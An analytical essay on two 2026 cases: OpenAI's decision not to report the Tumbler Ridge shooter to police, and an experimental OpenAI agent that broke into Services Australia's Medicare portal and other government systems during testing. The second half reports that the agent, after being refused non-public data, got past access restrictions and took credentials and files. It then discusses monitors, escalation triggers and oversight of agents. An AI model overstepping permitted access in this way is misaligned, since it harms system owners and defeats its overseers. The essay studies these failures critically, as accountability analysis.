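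Finally, the rules should say which warnings must go to the top, so that a director can't choose to delay them. In September 2025 an internal memo at the benefits office warned that victims of the scandal were not getting all the relevant documents from their files. Sandra Palmen was by then the state secretary responsible for compensating them. According to de Kruif, in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, her ministry said the memo had never reached her.

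## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision to warn the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had read her conversations about gun violence and debated whether to call the police. OpenAI closed her account but did not report her. Its reviewers faced a harder question than Sandra Palmen, who had evidence that the Dutch benefits office had already treated parents unlawfully, because they had to judge what a stranger might do. Failing to report a real threat could lead to deaths, but a mistaken report would send police to the home of someone who had only typed something disturbing.

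### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canadian ministers after the shooting. About a dozen employees debated calling the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources.

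OpenAI referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, so it banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer the user to the police.

In February Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, and it told the police about that one too. RCMP officers had visited the home several times before the attack because of concerns about mental health.

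### Claims that managers overruled the reviewers

In September, 30 people who had been at the school, including teachers and students, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, where victims' families had already filed seven suits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia and the local school district then sued on 21 September, asking that OpenAI change ChatGPT and help pay for a new school.

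British Columbia's complaint, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, alleges that the reviewers who read the chats concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a higher threshold. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), this account comes from the Journal's reporting and from whistleblowers, so it is more than speculation, but no court has tested it.

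The September suits from the school also claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations to protect the company's image (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claims about the company's internal decisions false. He said that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations had not outweighed safety (Dnews, *OpenAI*).

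The reviewers and their managers may have read the chats in the same way and disagreed only about the rule. OpenAI required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and a reviewer can think a threat is credible without thinking it is imminent. But if the managers were protecting the company's image, their decision was wrong whatever the rule was.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the suits, 41 of them by November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), its main arguments are that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone because it isn't a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI has also asked to move the case to a court in British Columbia, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on that request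 for 17 December.

On 3 December Corley refused to keep most of the conversations secret. OpenAI had argued that publishing them might harm the RCMP's investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked the court to seal them, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Corley allowed the parties to black out one person's name and instructions for making weapons, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints publicly by 8 December.

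### Changes at OpenAI and in Canadian law

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that under its revised criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June to the police. The company still looked for an imminent and credible risk, but it had made the criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to a chatbot. Mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. In April Altman published a letter apologising for the company not alerting the police.

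OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that same month, describes the process. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, act against the account or pass it on. A small number of cases go to a second stage, where staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company tells the police.

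In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had applied the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. When an organisation lowers its threshold, it has an obvious reason to review the cases that fell just short of the old one. A reviewer who had lost an argument over one of those cases in June could reasonably have asked for it to be reconsidered in the autumn.

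Canada had not changed its law by early December. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reported that Bill C-34, the government's proposed Safe Social Media Act, was still before a parliamentary committee and that the minister responsible was open to "reasonable" amendments. The bill would require social media and chatbot companies to publish safety plans. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, a law firm's summary, says these plans must describe any protocols for escalating serious risks to the police and include figures on how often the company does so. A new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Neither provision would itself require a company to contact the police.

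The provisions would, however, let outsiders see the threshold. The cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that the public can't tell whether a safety system works if the company keeps its threshold private. For now, finding out requires a regulator or a lawsuit. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over documents about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

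### The Tarasoff ruling

In its argument about psychotherapists, OpenAI refers to a well-known California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

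Her parents sued. The law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California decided that the relationship between therapist and patient was one of them. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. An earlier ruling in the same case had imposed only a duty to warn.

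A dissenting judge, William Clark, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists, who are poor at predicting violence, would give too many warnings. There is some evidence for his first prediction. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or said less in it. One comparison of states can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

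California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn local parents or the police because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability in a similar way. OpenAI says that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If that is true and she did not threaten any identifiable person, even a licensed therapist in California might have had no legal duty to warn.

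Canadian law uses a different test. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist break confidentiality about a man who planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be serious, and whether the danger was imminent. A school's students could be such a group. The court also accepted that a danger could be imminent even if the harm was some time away, as long as the threat created a sense of urgency. However, it ruled only that the psychiatrist was allowed to disclose the danger, not that disclosure was required.

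### How far a reviewer resembles a therapist

A therapist and an AI company may both learn of a danger that nobody else knows about from someone who thought they were speaking privately. This would matter morally even if the therapist had no licence. A hairdresser whose client described a plan to shoot up a school would have some duty to tell someone, and it would be odd if a company with a department for detecting threats had less of a duty.

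But a therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant, see him again, involve his family or arrange treatment. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text by a stranger who may be writing a novel. She may have to guess the person's age, circumstances and sense of humour, and she can't ask follow-up questions. She has worse evidence about any one person than a therapist does, even though she may have far more of their words.

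She also has fewer ways to help. OpenAI could close the account, call the police or do nothing. Waiting for more evidence can be a reasonable alternative to reporting, but it is much less useful once the account is closed, because the reviewers can no longer see what the person writes there. If OpenAI thought the danger was real but not yet imminent, banning the person without reporting them left nobody well placed to notice if it became imminent. Leaving the account open would also have been hard to defend, because the company would have kept serving someone it suspected of planning violence.

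OpenAI promises its users less confidentiality than a therapist promises clients. According to Tom's Hardware, its privacy policy for Canadians already let it share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. British Columbia cites this policy against the argument that privacy prevented a report. Few people read such policies, though, and a user who confides in ChatGPT may feel that she is talking to a kind of counsellor.

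A reviewer, like a therapist, has a duty because she knows of a danger to other people and can do something about it. Her duty is weaker in the individual case because she knows less about the person. Reviewers also have to apply this duty across hundreds of millions of users, and at that scale even very careful reviewers will make many mistakes.

### When a report is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how sure a reviewer should be before reporting a user to the police. Let p be the probability that the user is planning an attack. Let C be the harm done by a false report, mainly to the person the police visit. Let H be the average harm prevented by reporting a real planner. H is smaller than the harm of an attack, because some planners would never have gone through with it and the police wouldn't stop all the others.

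A report has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

and moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a true report averts 100 times as much harm as a false one causes, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent. If it averts only four times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. A reviewer should therefore want much better evidence before reporting a threat to punch someone than before reporting a threat to attack a school.

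One percent is far below what most people would call a credible and imminent risk. The formula also has no separate term for imminence, because a child's death in eight months is as great a loss as a child's death tomorrow. Imminence matters only because a distant attack is less certain and leaves time for other measures, such as further investigation. So the formula supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target, means and timing, and it suggests that the old threshold was too high for mass shootings. But that conclusion depends on how many harmless people a company would have to report to catch a dangerous one.

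### Nine true reports and a thousand false ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated system flags 100,000 users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Skilled human reviewers refer 90 percent of the planners to the police and wrongly refer only 1 percent of the other flagged users.

| | Real planners | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to police | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
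| Not referred | 1 | about 98,990 | about 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one referral in a hundred is correct, although the reviewers are right about 99 percent of users. This is because planners are so rare that even a small error rate among other users produces far more wrong referrals than correct ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on H. Suppose each planner would kill eight people if she attacked, one planner in ten would attack, and a referral gives the police a one-in-five chance of stopping her. Each true referral then saves 0.16 lives on average, and nine save about 1.4, or about one life for every 700 needless referrals. If every planner would attack, referrals save one life for every 70 needless ones. Many people would accept 70 unpleasant conversations with a police officer to save a life, and perhaps 700, if unpleasantness were the only harm.

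In this example, better reviewing would help most by reducing false referrals. Catching the tenth planner as well would add one true referral, while cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would remove 900 false ones and make about one referral in twelve correct. Extra care presumably matters in the cases a reviewer debates with a dozen colleagues. She should also consider the probability for the individual user, since the 0.9 percent average covers both vague anger and detailed plans.

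The police may have evidence that she lacks. A user might have a 0.9 percent chance of being a planner. If the police have a record, such as an earlier threat, that is ten times as common among planners as among other flagged users, the chance rises to about 8 percent. In Tumbler Ridge the RCMP had visited the home and OpenAI had read the chats, but nobody had both kinds of information before the shooting. This is the best argument for sending the police a report that wouldn't justify a visit by itself.

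### Privacy and the people police visit

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) opposes lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. He warns that this would encourage companies to watch users more closely and would expose people to police investigations over private writing. The same standard would presumably apply to emails and documents stored online. He would first require companies to publish their policies and the number of reports they make.

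By his argument, the formula leaves out a harm if C covers only the person a company wrongly reports. Every user who hears about the reports may become more guarded. A frightened teenager who stops telling ChatGPT about his violent thoughts may not tell anyone else, and then nobody will direct him to help. A large number of reports could also make each true one less useful, because police who have received a thousand false alarms will probably respond to the next report more slowly and take it less seriously.

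Police visits can also be dangerous. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, while checking on her welfare. He said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. Such deaths are rare, but they matter a good deal when a system prone to false alarms saves an average of only one life per 700 referrals.

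Some users will be more likely than others to be wrongly referred to the police. People with psychosis may write about violence because they are afraid, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts of hurting others that horrify them. Suppose a fifth of the 100,000 flagged users are seriously mentally ill, and reviewers wrongly refer 3 percent of them but only 0.5 percent of the rest. That makes 600 false referrals among 20,000 ill people and 400 among the other 80,000. The overall error rate is still 1 percent, but an ill person is six times as likely to be wrongly referred, and may be less able to cope with an armed officer at the door. Amsterdam's analysts could compare groups because they had data on nationality. OpenAI presumably can't make the same comparison because it has no reliable record of its users' diagnoses, and it would be alarming if it tried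 to compile one.

This shows that the right threshold for reporting depends on what happens after a report, though not that the company should have stayed silent in June 2025. If a specialist reads the file, checks it against police records and sends a mental-health worker where that is safe, a false report does less harm and a lower threshold makes sense. But if every report brings officers with guns drawn, the threshold should be much higher. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore ask its contacts in the RCMP how the police will respond.

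### After the company says no

If a reviewer recommends a referral and her managers refuse, she should first find out why. If colleagues who read the same conversations thought they were fiction, and can point to the passages that convinced them, she should probably become less worried. If the managers refused because a report might embarrass the company, her estimate of the danger shouldn't change, because she has learned nothing about the user.

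A reviewer who is overruled should record her recommendation, the evidence for it and the reasons for the refusal. She can then ask someone more senior, or a behavioural expert outside the management chain, to read the file. She can also ask for a smaller step than a referral, such as another review on a fixed date or monitoring for new accounts by the same person. These requests take the company little effort, and she still has more she can do after being overruled once.

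Calling the police herself is a much bigger step. The usual theories of whistleblowing deal with an organisation's wrongdoing, but here the danger comes from a customer. American law lets a provider disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but that permission belongs to the company. An employee who discloses messages on her own may lose her job or face legal trouble.

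Another reason for restraint is that false reports become more likely when any one employee can call the police alone. Suppose twelve employees discuss a harmless user, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that he is about to kill someone. If their errors are independent and each may act alone, the chance that at least one calls the police is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the person with the most extreme judgement tends to decide for everybody. A reviewer who is the only one of twelve to see a danger should therefore give weight to the judgement of the other eleven.

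The argument weakens if several reviewers agree with her, or if the people who overruled them never read the chats. It also assumes the others were trying to judge the danger. If a user describes a definite plan, the managers won't reconsider, and there is no time to persuade them, she may go to the police. If the evidence is strong enough, it would be hard to blame her for breaking a confidentiality agreement to do so.

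She should tell the police only what they need to find the person and assess the threat. She shouldn't go to a newspaper, because that could expose a harmless user and can't protect anyone in time.

The lawsuits allege that reviewers read and assessed the conversations, then recommended a police referral to the people with the authority to make one. If so, the reviewers did most of what their role required. The people who received the recommendation owe the families an explanation, whether or not they were at fault.

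### Judging June by what happened in February

Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's conversations now knows that a shooting followed. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events. Those who were told how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Readers of the court records will have the same difficulty judging how likely the shooting seemed beforehand. They will also see messages sent after June 2025, which the reviewers could not have considered.

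OpenAI's defence relies on hindsight in places. According to Infobae, the company points out that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. That may matter to whether the chatbot contributed to the attack, but it can't justify a decision made in June. The fact that she never mentioned the school is also weak evidence for OpenAI, because nobody knew before the attack to look for mentions of a school. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would report the account today is similarly weak evidence against the June decision, because she made it when everyone knew what Van Rootselaar had done.

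Geist thinks people should judge OpenAI by the procedures it had and whether it followed them. This guards against hindsight bias, but it is too generous if OpenAI wrote the procedures itself, because a company can follow a bad procedure perfectly. For example, an insurer's procedure might give doctors one second to review each claim. OpenAI's threshold for warning the police also has to be reasonable, given what was at stake and what the company could have known.

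An investigator could fairly test OpenAI's decision by mixing the June 2025 file, exactly as the reviewers saw it, with a few hundred other accounts flagged that month and giving them all to experienced threat assessors who don't know which is which. If most of the assessors picked out this file and few others, OpenAI missed a warning it should have acted on. If they also picked out a hundred people who never hurt anyone, the decision would look more like a reasonable mistake, and the families would be asking for a policy that also sends the police to those hundred people. The police had already been to the house before the shooting, and as Bruno points out, even a clear warning would leave open whether a report would have prevented it.

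## The Medicare portal breach and disclosing harm done by an AI agent

OpenAI's reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case had to guess what a stranger might do, but the Medicare case concerns something OpenAI's own software had already done. In August 2026, the company's security staff learned that two months earlier one of its AI agents had broken into a website of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching websites and downloading files, without asking a person to approve each one. OpenAI took another month to tell the agency. Few people would deny that it had a duty to do so, but it is less clear when that duty began. An agent that works too fast for anyone to follow also needs a different kind of oversight.

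### From the breach to the apology

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then entered Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

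| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
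| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure becomes public |
| 29 September | OpenAI's apology appears |
| 6 October | OpenAI gives evidence to a parliamentary inquiry |

The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't hold individual records. OpenAI's agents also obtained configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and configuration data and survey totals from Victoria's health department. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible.

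Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing old agent runs, after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking and for telling the agency what it found. But its duty to tell the agency was also more pressing because the agency depended on it for the information.

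### When the duty to tell begins

The duty to disclose could begin when the company suspects a breach, when it confirms one, or when it fully understands what happened. OpenAI waited until it had something close to a full understanding. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

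A short delay to check the facts is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes people's time. But the month of checking did not produce an accurate account. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company said that the model had retrieved some. This mistake could have mattered, because an agency that knows its credentials may have leaked can change them. A provisional notice in August, followed by corrections, would have helped Services Australia more than a late one that sounded final.

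Services Australia could also establish the facts. Its own testers began checking the report on a Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday. A false alarm would therefore have taken up about two days of a small team's time. A mistaken call to the police about a ChatGPT user would do much more harm, so a company needs much less evidence to warn an agency about a vulnerability than to make that call.

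However, the duty should begin only when a person has examined the record and thinks that an agent probably entered a particular system without permission. That examination might take a few hours or days. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so forwarding every flag would overwhelm agencies with false alarms. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so by this standard the email was at least 29 days late.

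Another possible reason for silence is that news of an open vulnerability helps attackers. Security researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the owner privately and allow time for repairs before they publish. The risk of attack can justify keeping the public waiting, but it is a reason to tell the owner sooner, because someone else could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Services Australia could reasonably ask for time to secure the portal. The government's need for time to prepare a press conference is a weaker reason for delay, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

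### The duty of candour in medicine

Hospitals have faced the same temptation to investigate before disclosing harm. After an inquiry into poor care and deaths at Stafford Hospital, England introduced regulations in 2014 that impose a duty of candour on healthcare providers. When a provider becomes aware of a serious safety incident, it must tell the patient or their representative as soon as reasonably practicable. It must do this in person, give a truthful account of what it knows at that point, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then provide a written account. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty to be open with patients.

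The requirement to share what is known so far would have removed OpenAI's main reason for waiting, and the requirement to speak in person would have ruled out relying on a public mailbox. The mailbox was the agency's usual address for vulnerability reports, and the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Kwon said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But the mailbox was meant for outsiders who notice a weakness, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had exploited one.

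The English regulations apply only if an incident has caused or could cause a certain level of harm to a patient. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a rule copied directly from medicine might have let OpenAI stay silent. Unauthorised entry to a computer system should be enough to require disclosure, because the owner can't assess the damage until it knows about the entry. An agency may also hold records that the intruder can't see, such as evidence that somebody else used the same weakness.

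Medicine also offers a way to reduce the fear of disclosing harm. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. A company whose agent has entered a government system has similar fears, since Australian ministers asked whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a HeadTopics repost of other reporting, says the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that under the government's plans, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible if it rewards the report without excusing the carelessness that led to the breach.

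### Who tells whom

Services Australia had the strongest claim to be told, because it could repair the portal. If the agent had read personal records, the people in those records would also have had a claim to be told. The government's security agencies needed the information to look for similar intrusions elsewhere, and the public had an interest in knowing how well its institutions were protected.

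Services Australia added to OpenAI's delay by taking almost 36 hours to notice the email. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about four days later. An organisation that invites warnings has to read them promptly and know which ones to pass on.

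An employee who finds a breach should escalate it at once, and someone at the company should have the authority to notify the owner without waiting for a committee. OpenAI could also require senior approval and written reasons for delaying a notice, instead of requiring approval to send one. Otherwise, when everyone is waiting for someone else to establish one more fact, it is hard to tell who decided to keep quiet.

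HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the government was formally told of the breach. Either OpenAI had failed to tell Altman about the breach in about three weeks, or he knew and missed an obvious chance to mention it. Either way, it would be unfair to put the whole blame on the security analysts who wrote the email.

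Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it understood what had happened. The week before the hearing, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. This suggests fast notice is feasible, though new real-time monitoring had made that intrusion easier to catch.

### Overseeing an agent nobody can follow

A quicker notice would still have come after the breach. No one at OpenAI could have approved each of the agent's steps beforehand, because people would have had to watch billions of runs. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while checking only overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a decent reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need her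 supervision, a pattern she wouldn't notice from any single refusal.

The proposed solution is for the overseer to do much of her work before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda". This states the agent's purposes and which of them takes priority, and limits the actions it may take and the tools and data it may use. Because no list of limits covers every case, the agenda also includes the values and duties that should guide the agent in other cases. Finally, it specifies escalation triggers, which are conditions in which the agent must stop and hand over to a person.

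For the Medicare task, the agenda would have given the purpose as answering a question from published figures, and one limit would have been to treat a refusal of access as final. It could have added that leaving a question unanswered is better than entering someone else's system. An attempt to reach non-public data would have been a good trigger. The agent made such an attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Services Australia, so a working trigger could have prevented the breach.

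An agent won't necessarily follow a written agenda, and Baum and colleagues describe three ways to enforce one: training the agent to respond to it, building restrictions into the way the agent makes decisions, and surrounding the agent with outside safeguards such as network blocks and monitors. OpenAI says its models were supposed to use published statistics, so the agent had a purpose and at least an implied limit, but OpenAI's safeguards did not hold it to them. In such cases Baum and colleagues would expect the provider to answer for the failure, whereas an overseer is at fault if she wrote a careless agenda or never read the logs. OpenAI can't use this distinction to shift responsibility, because it both built the agent and ran it.

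After the agent has finished, the overseer inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next run. People can do only a little of this inspection. Inspecting a billion runs at one minute each would keep more than 8,000 people busy for a year. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Random checks by people would probably miss rare breaches. If one run in a million involved a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

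Human overseers should therefore concentrate on runs in which a trigger fired, and on testing whether the triggers work. For example, they could set up a dummy website with a restricted area and see whether an agent that enters it sets off the alarm. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that improper internet use triggers an alarm, but overseers should want to know how often that alarm fails.

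### Agents that should not run yet

Baum and colleagues set three requirements for systems like these. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, compare the agent's actions with it, and revise it in time to affect later runs. They think current agents probably fall short, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until they can meet the requirements. Postponing would be expensive for companies that already rely on agents, but that doesn't justify making others bear the risk.

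The agent was connected to the live internet, so the portal was exposed to it even though OpenAI could say that this was an internal test and the model hadn't been deployed. The rule against deploying what nobody can oversee should cover any test in which an agent can reach other people's systems. A developer could let the agent practise on stored copies of websites first. The agent might then cope less well with the real internet, but that would be a problem for the developer, whereas a break-in harms somebody who never agreed to the test.

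Applying the account to OpenAI goes somewhat beyond its scope, because Baum and colleagues deal with one person supervising one or more agents and leave organisations for later work. In a company, different teams may write the agenda, build the safeguards and read the logs, so each could leave a problem to the others.

### Luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck is the problem that how much blame people deserve seems to depend partly on things outside their control. Suppose two researchers write equally careful agendas, but only one of their agents comes across a badly protected website. After a break-in, almost any agenda will look inadequate, so judging the researcher by the agenda may treat bad luck as a fault. Baum and colleagues reply that both researchers are answerable for their agents' conduct, whether or not they are at fault. They hold that luck affects only whether the researchers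 can justify or excuse that conduct, and that a gap in the agenda is an excuse if the researcher couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

The reply protects an unlucky researcher from automatic blame, but it does less about a lucky one, because usually nobody asks her to explain anything. OpenAI was lucky that the portal where its agent ignored restrictions held no individual records. The same behaviour elsewhere might have exposed patients. Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. He may be right, but the contents of the portal are weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's controls.

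Another objection is that a company could appear to be in control by producing agendas, inspection records and revision histories while its agents carry on as before. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't prevent this, but think it makes the pretence easier to identify. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a compliance checklist, and reading an agent's whole course of action is different from storing its logs. The overseer also remains accountable, however complete her paperwork is.

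Outsiders can detect the pretence only if they have access to the documents and the system. They could change one limit in the agenda to see whether the agent behaves differently, and ask for an example of an inspection that led to a revision. If the agent's behaviour stays the same and nobody can find an example, the documents are probably only for show.

### What California's law requires

The EU has its own rules on incident reporting, but OpenAI is based in California, where a law known as SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds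 of incident:

| Incident under SB 53 | Does the Medicare breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, causes death or injury | No, because the agent entered Services Australia's system and nobody was injured |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
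| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, although OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because OpenAI's account describes an agent evading Services Australia's restrictions, not deceiving OpenAI |

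The breach was therefore almost certainly not reportable under SB 53. If it had been, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has entered, so OpenAI could have complied fully without Services Australia finding out.

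The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. Their employer may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

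These protections would have done little for an OpenAI security analyst who wanted to warn Services Australia in August. Her job might not have qualified, a foreign agency isn't among the permitted recipients, and a breach of a statistics portal falls well short of a catastrophic risk. An older California law gives broader protection to employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. It might have helped her if she had gone to her managers or the American authorities, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any law.

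### Australia's proposed reporting rules

Australia may adopt a broader duty. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means actions by an AI system that its users did not intend. The Medicare breach would fit this description even though it injured nobody.

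The government has also promised a new AI safety regulator and will consider making it an offence to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI model. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations do not yet create a reporting duty or set a start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, the government has not published the review's findings, even though it has complained about OpenAI's lack of openness.

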